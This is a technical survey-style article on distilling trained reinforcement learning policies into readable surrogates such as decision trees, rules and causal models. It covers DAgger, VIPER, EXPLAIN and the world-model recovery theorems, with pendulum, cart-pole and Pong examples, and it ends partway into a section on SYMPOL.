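# Distilling learned control policies into symbolic and causal abstractions

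## Learned policies, distillation and causal models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that returns a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state the agent observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and inspecting the network's weights tells a person almost nothing about why it acts as it does. Researchers have therefore tried to turn trained policies into something readable, such as a decision tree, a formula, a short program, a set of logical rules, a state machine or a causal model. How far anyone can trust the readable version as an account of the original policy depends on how researchers obtained and checked it.

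### A pendulum and its vocabulary

Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a simulated task from a widely used library of test environments, is small enough to illustrate all the terms. A rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor has to swing it upright and keep it there. The state consists of three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity. The action is a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres. An episode starts at a random angle with a small random velocity and lasts 200 steps. At every step the environment pays the reward

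r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 τ²),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity and τ the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor off. A rod that hangs motionless earns about −9.9 per step. The motor is too weak to lift the rod in one go, so a good policy first rocks it back and forth to build up speed.

The return is the total reward from some step onwards. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as

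G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Two further quantities describe what a policy can expect. The value function v(s) is the average return from state s when the policy stays in control. The Q-function q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For a rod that is just starting to tip over at the top, the Q-function is much higher for a torque that pushes it back than for one that pushes it further over. For a rod hanging dead still, a push to the left and a push to the right are equally good under a policy that handles both sides equally well. Some algorithms learn the Q-function and take the action with the highest value; others adjust the policy itself.

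A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common size for a task like this, has 4,481 weights and biases, all open to inspection. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since we can trace each output through its vectors and weights. But the trace doesn't describe the network's behavior in the terms people use to think about pendulums, such as "it pushes in the direction of motion until the rod has enough speed".

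### Copying a policy into a readable model

Distillation produces such statements by treating the trained network as a teacher. One runs the original policy, records the states it visits and the action it outputs in each, and fits a simpler model, the surrogate, to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the network's own outputs as the correct answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts the general problem as a minimisation: among all models g of a readable kind, find the one with the smallest

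L(g, h) + λR(g),

where L measures the mismatch with the teacher h, R measures the complexity of g, and λ sets how much mismatch one will accept for a simpler model. An invented surrogate for the pendulum might have two rules: if the rod is more than 24 degrees from upright, apply full torque in the direction in which it is moving; otherwise push against both the lean and the motion.

Researchers were extracting rules and trees from neural network classifiers in the 1990s, before deep reinforcement learning. According to the survey, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1995) was an early case from which later distillation methods followed. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) applied a modern rule extractor to networks that played Pong. The score fell from 19.0 to 15.0 in one configuration and from 17.0 to −15.8 in another.

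A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the original balances the rod so well that it never leans more than a few degrees once it is up. A surrogate trained only on the original's episodes, a method called behaviour cloning, then sees almost no examples of a rod at 15 degrees and falling. Eventually it outputs a slightly wrong torque, the rod leans further than it ever did in the training data, and the surrogate has to extrapolate, so its next error is likely to be larger. Past about 24 degrees, even full torque cannot hold up a one-metre, one-kilogram rod, and the rod swings round again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this compounding of errors, which in the worst case grows with the square of the episode's length.

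Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training states from the surrogate's own episodes. On the pendulum it runs as follows:

1. Let the original policy control the rod for some episodes, and store each state together with the torque the policy outputs there.
2. Fit a surrogate to the stored pairs.
3. Let the surrogate control the rod, and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
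4. Feed each of those states to the original policy and store the torque it outputs, without applying that torque.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new surrogate to the whole collection, and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the method keeps the surrogate that did best on validation data. In an optional variant, the teacher takes over for a fraction of the steps in the early rounds, when the surrogate is still so poor that it would mostly collect states no decent controller would reach. The fourth step takes a lot of work when the teacher is a human driver or pilot but very little when it is a network, which is why the method suits distillation so well. The method assumes that the teacher's output is worth copying even in states the teacher seldom visits, but nothing in the teacher's training guarantees that.

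Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the procedures in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by fitting roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks. Behaviour cloning gave lower returns than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. They also tested Q-DAgger, a variant that weights each state by its value minus the Q-value of the worst action available there. A state where a wrong torque ruins the swing therefore gets more weight than one where any torque works. Q-DAgger needs a Q-function and a finite list of actions, so using it on the pendulum would first require dividing the torque range into a few levels.

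### Fidelity and return

How good is the copy? Fidelity, in its plainest form, is the share of states in which surrogate and original output the same action:

fidelity = (number of states with equal actions) / (number of states compared).

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which states it was measured on. A surrogate can agree with the original policy in almost all the states the original visits, yet disagree in most of the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control. Two continuous torques are almost never exactly equal, so one has to compare rounded torques or report the average gap. The survey on combinatorial optimization also distinguishes agreement on a finite sample from equivalence, where the two models give the same output for every input in a stated domain. Sampling alone cannot establish equivalence over a continuous range of states.

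Return is the other common yardstick, and the two can point in opposite directions. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled agents trained on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently by firing its engines. One of the agents was a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network as its Q-function. Two of its surrogates came out like this:

| Surrogate of the DQN agent | States with the same action as the original | Return as a percentage of the original's |
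|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agreed with the network more often but earned less than half the network's return. The logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action, agreed less often but earned almost twice the network's return. These results come from one fairly weak agent in one environment, so the percentages may exaggerate the difference. A linear regression fitted to the same network, for example, came out at −1,471%. Still, the results show that agreement and return can't be inferred from each other.

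On the pendulum task, a surrogate's fidelity and its return can differ widely. Because a competent policy spends most of an episode holding the rod upright, a surrogate that copies the balancing perfectly but pushes the wrong way during the swing-up could score high fidelity on the original's states and never get the rod off the bottom. A surrogate that starts its swing to the right wherever the original starts to the left would disagree with the original throughout the swing-up, but might earn exactly the same return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That order suits someone who wants a simple controller, but fidelity seems the better primary measure for someone who wants to know what the original does, because a surrogate that earns twice the original's return is clearly behaving differently.

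### Training a readable policy from the start

The question of fidelity does not arise if the policy is never trained as an opaque network. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes two prevailing approaches, training a readable model inside the agent and training a network as usual and distilling it afterwards. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 54 works of the first kind and 34 of the second in the literature up to 2024. The 54 include 20 works on hierarchical policies, which split a task into sub-tasks, and eight of those 20 did not aim for interpretability.

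Decision trees are hard to train directly because the usual training methods need smooth functions, and a tree jumps from one action to another at each threshold. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, address this with a method called SYMPOL. It uses the tree with its sharp thresholds whenever the agent acts, and treats the thresholds as smooth only when computing how to adjust them. The tree that earns the reward during training is therefore the same one that a person later reads. Alternatives that train a smooth model and convert it into a tree afterwards lost much of their return in the conversion when tested on the pendulum. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the gap between directly trained and distilled trees narrows in some simple grid worlds, where the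 environment has little randomness and copying is easy.

A tree trained this way needs no separate explanation, but it doesn't explain any other policy. An operator who wants to understand a network that already runs a plant still needs distillation or some other method of studying that network.

### Causal models and interventions

A surrogate predicts which action follows from which state. Many questions about a policy concern something else, namely what would happen if some part of the system were different. Structural causal models are the standard tool for these. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define one by three ingredients: a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the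 noise. One step of the pendulum gives this graph:

```
           reward
          ↗      ↖
     state  ───→  torque
          ↘      ↙
         next state
```

The policy is the equation represented by the arrow from state to torque. The laws of motion give the equation for the next state, and the formula given earlier is the equation for the reward. Here the noise is mainly the random starting position, plus any randomness in the policy.

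An intervention changes one of the equations from outside and leaves the rest alone. Setting the torque to zero at step 40 deletes the arrow from state to torque for that step, whereas adding 0.3 to whatever torque the policy outputs keeps the arrow and shifts the result. Interventions matter because records of undisturbed behaviour can mislead. In a log of a good pendulum policy, large torques go together with low rewards because the policy pushes hard when the rod hangs low, and the low position causes the low reward. The torque itself never lowers the reward by more than 0.004 per step. Someone might conclude from the log that the motor should push less, but with the motor off, the rod would stay at the bottom.

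Over 200 steps the full graph has hundreds of variables, too many to be an explanation. Causal abstraction is the relation between such a detailed model and a small one that behaves in the same way under intervention. It requires a translation from detailed states to values of the small model's variables, and another from detailed interventions to interventions on those variables. Intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result should give the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the small model. For example, "energy at step 75" can't be the single cause of the later return if two changes to the torque leave the rod with the same energy at that step but lead to clearly different returns. Kekić and colleagues learn a two-variable model of this kind from data, with a learned summary of states and torques as the cause and the later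 return as the effect. They accept approximate agreement because an exact match is often unachievable.

### Three targets of explanation

"Why did the policy do that?" can be a question about at least three things: which action the policy takes in each state, what makes it succeed or fail in its environment, or what the network computes to get from state to action. Beechey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, such as a value function. They show that confusing these makes explanations ambiguous or wrong, and that earlier work on assigning credit to features of the state had not explained outcomes.

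In the pendulum task, one of the policies that Kekić and colleagues studied received more reward when it swung the rod clockwise than counter-clockwise, although the task is symmetric. A perfect surrogate of that policy would contain the bias in its rules, but one would still have to run the surrogate or the original in the environment, or analyse the physics, to learn that the bias reduces reward.

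A perfect surrogate also doesn't show how the network computes its output. Two networks can output the same torque in every state but compute it differently, one by tracking something like the rod's energy and the other by storing separate responses for different regions of the state space, and the same two-rule surrogate would fit both. Telling them apart requires experiments on the network's internal activations, such as interchange interventions, which set some activations to the values they would take on a different input. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, researchers can measure and set every variable inside them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

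## Theorems on copying a policy and on recovering a causal model from it

Two groups of theorems concern how well a readable model can replace a policy. The first bounds the return a surrogate can lose by copying the policy imperfectly. The second shows that, under strong assumptions, a capable policy's actions determine a model of its environment. Both treat the policy as a black box that maps states to actions.

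### What one wrong action can cost

Take a task in which every step pays a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts T steps. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, π\* for the original policy and π̂ for the surrogate. Suppose behaviour cloning yields a surrogate that disagrees with the original in a share ε of the states the original visits. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues quote for this case is

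J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ T²ε.

With 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the right-hand side is 400, twice the most any policy could lose. In some problems the loss does grow with the square of T, so no proof could give a general bound that grows more slowly.

A better bound needs two changes. One measures ε on the states that the surrogate itself reaches. The other introduces a number u, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the original takes over again immediately afterwards. Then

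J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ uTε.

The proof considers episodes in which the surrogate controls the first t steps and the original policy controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes nothing if the two policies agree in the state at that step, and lowers the expected return by at most u if they disagree. Moving it from the start of the episode to the end takes T such moves, with Tε expected disagreements, so the surrogate loses at most uTε in expected return. For u = 5 and the same 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the loss is at most 10.

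The size of u depends on the task and on how well the original policy recovers from mistakes. On the pendulum, a wrong torque while the rod is almost upright does little harm, because a good policy corrects the lean within a few steps. A wrong torque close to the 24-degree limit can force the policy to swing the rod up again. In the worst case, one mistake loses all the reward that would have followed, so u is proportional to T and the bound again grows with T².

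DAgger's own theorem connects this bound to the training procedure by guaranteeing that, after enough rounds, at least one of the surrogates loses no more than uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average training loss that any single policy of the readable kind could achieve, in hindsight, over the states from all N rounds. If the procedure records only a few episodes per round, the number of rounds it needs grows with u²T². The theorem does not guarantee that ε_N is small, and when no formula or tree of the permitted size fits the original's actions, ε_N is large and the bound is weak.

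### Weighting disagreements by their cost

DAgger's bound charges every disagreement at the highest price, u, even though most disagreements may be harmless. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, charge each one at its actual price. Their loss for a surrogate in state s at time t is

ℓ_t(s) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s, π̂(s)),

where V and Q are the original's value function and Q-function for the steps that remain. The loss is the return one gives up by taking the surrogate's action once and letting the original carry on.

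Their lemma equates the sum of these losses with the whole return gap. If one adds up the expected losses over the states the surrogate visits in an episode, the total is exactly J(π\*) − J(π̂). To see why, write out one step. The Q-value of the surrogate's action is the reward at that step plus the expected value of the next state, so the expected loss at step t is

V_t(s_t) − r_t − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}).

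In the sum over all steps, each next-state value cancels against the first term of the following step. This leaves V_0(s_0), the original's expected return, minus the rewards the surrogate collected.

The argument does not require the original policy to be optimal. The loss is negative wherever the surrogate picks a better action than the original would have. The logistic regression that achieved a higher return than Qian and colleagues' lunar lander policy must therefore have a negative total loss.

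The exact loss is awkward to minimise, so Q-DAgger trains on an upper bound. It multiplies a smooth stand-in for "agrees or disagrees" by the state weight introduced earlier,

w_t(s) = V_t(s) − min_a Q_t(s, a).

With ε_N now standing for the lowest average weighted loss, the theorem says that for any chosen probability below 1, enough rounds yield a surrogate with

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ Tε_N + a constant, up to logarithmic factors,

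with at least that probability. The factor u has gone from the formula, but it survives inside the weights, where it counts only in states in which the surrogate actually errs. A surrogate that is accurate in the critical states gets a bound proportional to T, whereas DAgger's bound can be proportional to T² for the same surrogate. The required number of rounds still grows with the square of the largest possible weighted loss, so a task with very costly mistakes remains expensive to train on.

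### A chain on which the worse surrogate agrees more

Bastani and colleagues built a small environment to show how far agreement and return can diverge. With k = 9 and T = 30 it is a row of 19 states:

```
end ← s₋₉ ← s₋₈ ↔ s₋₇ ↔ … ↔ s₀ ↔ … ↔ s₈ → s₉ → end
             ↓                             (29.5)
            goal → end
            (30)
```

The agent starts at s₀ and can move left, right or down. The goal state gives a reward of 30 and can be reached only by moving down from s₋₈. The state s₉ at the right-hand end gives 30 minus a small constant, here 0.5. All other states give no reward, and an unavailable move, such as down from s₀, ends the episode. The best policy, which serves as the original, moves left eight times, then down, and receives 30.

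Suppose the readable class contains only two surrogates, "always left" and "always right". The first matches the original until s₋₈, where it moves past the goal and falls off the end. The second moves away from the goal from the start and collects 29.5. Each makes ten moves before its episode ends.

| Surrogate | Disagreements with the original | Sum of V − Q | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 30 | 0 |
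| Always right | 9 of 10 | 0.5 | 29.5 |

Readers can check the second column by hand. Each step to the right from s₀ up to s₈ loses nothing, because the original could still turn round and reach the goal in time. From s₈, the goal is 17 moves away. Only the ninth disagreement, the step into s₉, makes the goal unreachable, and it loses 0.5. The single disagreement of "always left" loses all 30.

Minimizing a loss that counts disagreements selects the surrogate that earns no return, while minimizing the value-weighted loss selects "always go right", which earns almost the full return. But a person who read that surrogate as an account of the original policy would conclude that the policy heads for s₉, when it goes the other way. The lemma and the theorem limit only the lost return, so a surrogate can satisfy them while disagreeing with the original wherever disagreement loses little return.

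The example also shows a weakness in the practical version of the loss. The table uses the exact return lost by the action each surrogate takes, but Q-DAgger weights a state by the return lost by the worst action in it. On this chain, moving down from any of the states s₀ to s₈ ends the episode and loses 30, so all of them get a weight of 30. "Always left" then has a weighted total of 30 and "always right" a total of 270, which again ranks the two surrogates in the wrong order. The weights help only if the worst action loses little return in the states that don't matter. This is true of many control problems, but not of those where a disastrous action is available in such states, even if no sensible policy would take it.

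### Why greedily trained trees lose the guarantee

Both theorems assume a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues note that this requirement is stronger than that of ordinary classification. Refitting to all the data so far, as DAgger does, satisfies it when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl as a function of the model's parameters. Small changes in the data then move the best parameters only a little.

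The loss for a decision tree is not convex, because the tree's output jumps at each threshold. Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning algorithm with the required guarantee exists for decision trees. VIPER, their method for extracting trees, therefore uses the structure of Q-DAgger as a heuristic. In each round, it resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights and fits a tree to them with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm.

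CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the split that best separates the actions at the current node and never revisits the choice. Suppose the right action is "push" exactly when one of two switches is on and the other is off, and that all four combinations are equally common. Neither switch alone separates the actions, so a greedy algorithm scores them no higher than an irrelevant feature, although a tree with three splits would be perfect. The theorem's ε_N refers to the best tree in the class, which CART may not find. An exact search would solve only this half of the problem, because the best tree can still change abruptly from one round to the next.

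A NeurIPS reviewer of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) asked how VIPER's heuristics affect the theoretical result. The theorem doesn't apply to trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

The lemma still holds for trees, because it holds for any policy. One can train a tree by any method that works, run it, and attribute its lost return to individual decisions, but this requires the original policy's true Q-function. For networks trained without a Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. A weight computed this way reflects how strongly the network prefers some actions to others, which need not match how much reward depends on the choice.

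### EXPLAIN and its two-term bound

DAgger and Q-DAgger have to run the surrogate and keep querying the original. Sometimes only a log of the original's episodes is available. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method for this case, called EXPLAIN, and base it on a lower bound adapted from earlier work on policy improvement:

J(π̂) − J(π\*) ≥ A − [γ / (2(1 − γ)³)] · D².

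The first term, A, is the surrogate's expected advantage. An action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the gain from taking it once instead of following the original policy. To get A, this gain is averaged over the surrogate's actions in the states the original visits. If the original is optimal, A is at most zero. In the second term, D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and γ is the discount factor.

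The advantage is the loss used by Bastani and colleagues with its sign reversed. Their lemma averages this loss over the states the surrogate visits, which gives an exact equality. A fixed log contains only states the original policy reached, so EXPLAIN has to average over those and includes a D² term to cover the error this may cause. If the two policies are nearly identical everywhere, they visit nearly the same states and this term is small.

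The correction is very pessimistic. At γ = 0.99 its coefficient is 495,000. With rewards of at most 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound becomes vacuous once D exceeds about 0.014. Few readable surrogates will come that close to a network in every state. In training, Dispoto and colleagues replace D² with a sum of squared differences over states and actions, and they replace the coefficient with an adjustable weight, which they set to 0.01 in their pendulum runs. The bound explains why the training objective has two parts, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee about the trained surrogate's return.

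The squared differences reward copying everywhere, and the advantage term adds pressure where the choice of action affects the return. Dispoto and colleagues tested this with linear surrogates on a pole balanced on a moving cart. The original policy chose from 100 numbered actions, and a sine function converted each number into a force, so many different actions produced the same force. Copying alone came close to the original policy's performance. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its spread over six random seeds, because the surrogate no longer had to match the exact action when another had the same effect. Copying alone was enough on a version of Mountain Car, where a car must rock out of a valley and small errors matter less.

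They also applied EXPLAIN to an agent that traded a financial instrument using data on outstanding buy and sell orders. The original agent consisted of ensembles of decision trees and used most of its many input features. The linear surrogate came down to buying when the best buy offers had more volume than the best sell offers, and selling short when they had less. This rule is profitable only without transaction costs, which the simulation left out. The surrogate captured much of the original's profit, but the results do not include how often the two agents made the same decision, so the rule may describe the source of the profit better than it describes the policy.

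### Recovering a causal model from choices under intervention

The second group of theorems uses the policy to describe its environment, whereas a surrogate describes the policy itself. The intuition is that if an agent reliably picks the best action under many different conditions, we can infer from its choices what it would have to know about their consequences.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph of cause and effect with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent receives a description of an intervention on the environment and must respond well without retraining. Interventions include setting, shifting or flipping a variable, and mixtures in which one intervention happens with probability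 q and another with probability 1 − q.

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that matters for the utility.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is best under all conditions.
- The agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions.
- The environment's probabilities are not finely tuned. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, because in rare cases the effects of a variable cancel out exactly and leave no trace in the choices.

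Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes.

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and wins 1 if it is right. Let p be the unknown probability that the lawn is wet when someone forces the sprinkler on. The agent is told that someone will force the sprinkler on and, with probability 1 − q, will also force the lawn to be dry. With probability q, the lawn is left to respond to the sprinkler. The best bet is "dry" at q = 0 and "wet" at q = 1 if p > 1/2. The difference in expected winnings between the bets changes linearly with q, so there is exactly one switching point, where both bets are equally good. The lawn is wet with probability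 qp, so the switch occurs where qp = 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

Repeating the procedure with the sprinkler forced off gives a second probability. If the two differ, there is an arrow from sprinkler to lawn. Richens and Everitt work backwards in this way from the variables that enter the utility to their causes, then to those causes' own causes. A second theorem covers agents that fall short of the best utility by at most δ. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. A third theorem shows the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose well under such interventions.

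The first assumption excludes the pendulum and almost every other control task, because in these tasks the action changes the state on which later rewards depend. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but the theorem does not cover them. Requiring good decisions under every intervention is just as restrictive, because a typical network is trained on only a few kinds of disturbance.

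### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

The second recovery theorem does cover sequences of actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The quantity to recover is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

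The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The assumption about competence is that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

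|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has probability 0.3, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 yields an estimate of that probability accurate to within about 0.07, or about 0.02 at n = 1,001. Even an agent that often fails yields an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, though estimates for very rare transitions can still have large relative errors.

The proof again looks for a switching point, this time between two incompatible goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the argument in a form that is easy to follow:

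1. Ask the agent to visit state s and take action a there 100 times, returning to s after each trial.
2. Offer two ways to succeed. Either the action leads to s′ in at most r of the trials, or it does so in more than r.
3. Require the agent to declare its choice through its first action, say left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".
4. Raise r from 0 to 100 and note where the first action changes.

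An optimal agent picks whichever alternative is more likely. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the agent's choice switches when r reaches the median. If it switches at r = 30, the transition probability is close to 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, and the bound on its failures limits how far off the switch point can be. The agent never has to output a probability, and the person asking needs no access to its weights.

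Richens and colleagues also prove that recovering transition probabilities from a policy requires an agent that plans over several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal without revealing any transition probability, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the state it wants.

They tried the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it varied roughly inversely with the square root of the goal depth at which the agents still performed well on average. This suggests the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

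Cifuentes removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. For random agents, δ must be below one half. The two alternatives in an either-or goal cover every possibility, so their best success probabilities add up to 1. An agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin therefore succeeds half the time in any environment. If the standard of competence admits such an agent, its choices need not reveal anything about the environment.

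Most policies in the distillation literature pursue one fixed goal, so they cannot take these questions as input. A pendulum policy that only swings the rod upright, for example, has no input for "land in this position at most 30 times". According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for a single non-constant reward still contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Writing down such a policy takes the same number of bits, so in this sense the entire policy is information about the environment. However, 46 bits are far too few to determine several hundred transition probabilities with any precision.

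### What the choices leave open

Both recovery procedures take only choices as input, so two networks that choose identically yield the same recovered model, even if they compute differently. A table that lists the best action for every history and every goal in the test would yield transition probabilities just as accurate as those from a network that plans ahead with an explicit simulation. Someone can work out the probabilities from the table's entries, but nothing in the table represents a transition probability or predicts a next state.

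Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model for planning or anything else. Since a network's activations determine its choices, they must also contain this information, but the theorem does not show where.

The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from the agent's representation of it. The same algorithm can return the agent's own model if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be evidence that it has one.

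The two theorems also concern different kinds of causal knowledge. Transition probabilities give the effect of an action on the next state, but they generally do not determine which of two variables that change in the same step influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

The procedure can also miss knowledge that a network has. The network might hold an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its choices would then fall short of the required competence. A method that reads the activations might still find the model.

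## Experiments that distil policies into decision trees

The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger do not cover decision trees, so only experiments can show how well a tree replaces a network. Trees are still common because a reader can trace any decision from the top of the tree to the bottom.

### How a tree divides the states

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves along a track and has to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The only actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. An invented tree with four leaves might look like this:

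```
pole angle ≥ 0 (leaning right)?
├─ yes: angular velocity ≥ −0.4 rad/s?
│       ├─ yes: push right
│       └─ no:  push left
└─ no:  angular velocity ≥ 0.4 rad/s?
        ├─ yes: push right
        └─ no:  push left
```

In one example state, the cart is at 0.1 m and moves at −0.2 m/s, while the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and rotates at −0.6 rad/s, back towards the left. The angle is above zero, so the upper branch applies. The angular velocity is below −0.4, so the action is a push to the left, regardless of the cart's position and velocity. This makes sense because the pole is about to swing past upright, and a push to the left slows its rotation.

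The three tests divide the plane of angle and angular velocity into four rectangles with one action each, so the border between "left" and "right" is a staircase. A trained network's border is more likely to slope, since a fast rotation can make up for a small lean. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs many small steps to approximate a slope.

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyses lists of rules on a grid that divides each of d features into B intervals. If the states are spread evenly and the border between two actions slopes, the share of states where the rules choose the wrong action shrinks no faster than 1/B, while the number of grid cells on the border grows as B^(d−1). With the four features of cart-pole, halving the error means about eight times as many border cells. The number of rules may grow more slowly, because one rule can cover many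 cells, particularly if the border depends on only two features. A tree can also place its thresholds wherever they help most, but it still has to approximate a sloping border with boxes.

### VIPER's procedure and its 2018 results

Like DAgger, VIPER repeatedly runs the latest surrogate, records the original policy's action in each state the surrogate reaches, and refits the surrogate. Before each fit, however, VIPER draws a training sample from all the data collected so far, choosing each state with probability proportional to its Q-DAgger weight, which is the return that the worst action would lose there. CART then fits a tree to the sample. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

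Suppose the collection holds 900 cart-pole states in which a wrong push has a loss of 1, and 100 states in which the pole is close to falling and a wrong push has a loss of 50. The dangerous states make up 10% of the collection but about 85% of the sample, because their total weight is 5,000, compared with 900 for the others. A tree with few leaves will then use most of them to distinguish between the dangerous states.

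In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Pong. The original was a deep Q-network that worked from screen images and won every game 21–0. The tree did not get the images. Its input was a short list of hand-made features: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the paddle. The smallest trees that reached a given score differed greatly in size between VIPER and plain DAgger:

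| Average score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point made VIPER's tree six times as large. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, few enough for the verification software Bastani and colleagues had in mind but too many for a person to follow. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, their tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach 96% of the network's return. On a 200-step version of cart-pole, a tree with a single threshold and two leaves earned the full return.

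Later tests by other groups were less favourable to VIPER. Marton and colleagues compared it with a simpler DAgger-style method under the same depth limits and found almost no difference. With trees at most five tests deep, VIPER scored 457 and the simpler method 446 on a 500-step cart-pole, and they scored −200 and −197 respectively on LunarLander. VIPER's weighting may matter more in Pong, where the paddle's movements have no effect much of the time, than in tasks where nearly every action has a small effect.

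In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) obtained a nearly perfect cart-pole score from four-level VIPER trees. On LunarLander, a five-level tree scored 87, compared with the network's 245, and VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to pass 200. They also trained trees directly on the reward, using "oblique" splits that compare a weighted sum of all features with a threshold. Such a tree with 32 leaves scored 252. Its decision boundaries can slope, but each test involves eight numbers and is much harder to read.

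### SYMPOL and the case against distillation

Marton and colleagues attribute the poor returns of small trees to the conversion of a trained policy into a tree. The conversion loses whatever the tree cannot represent, so the reader receives a different policy from the one that training optimised. SYMPOL avoids this by training a tree from the start, with splits that each compare one feature with a threshold. It uses PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

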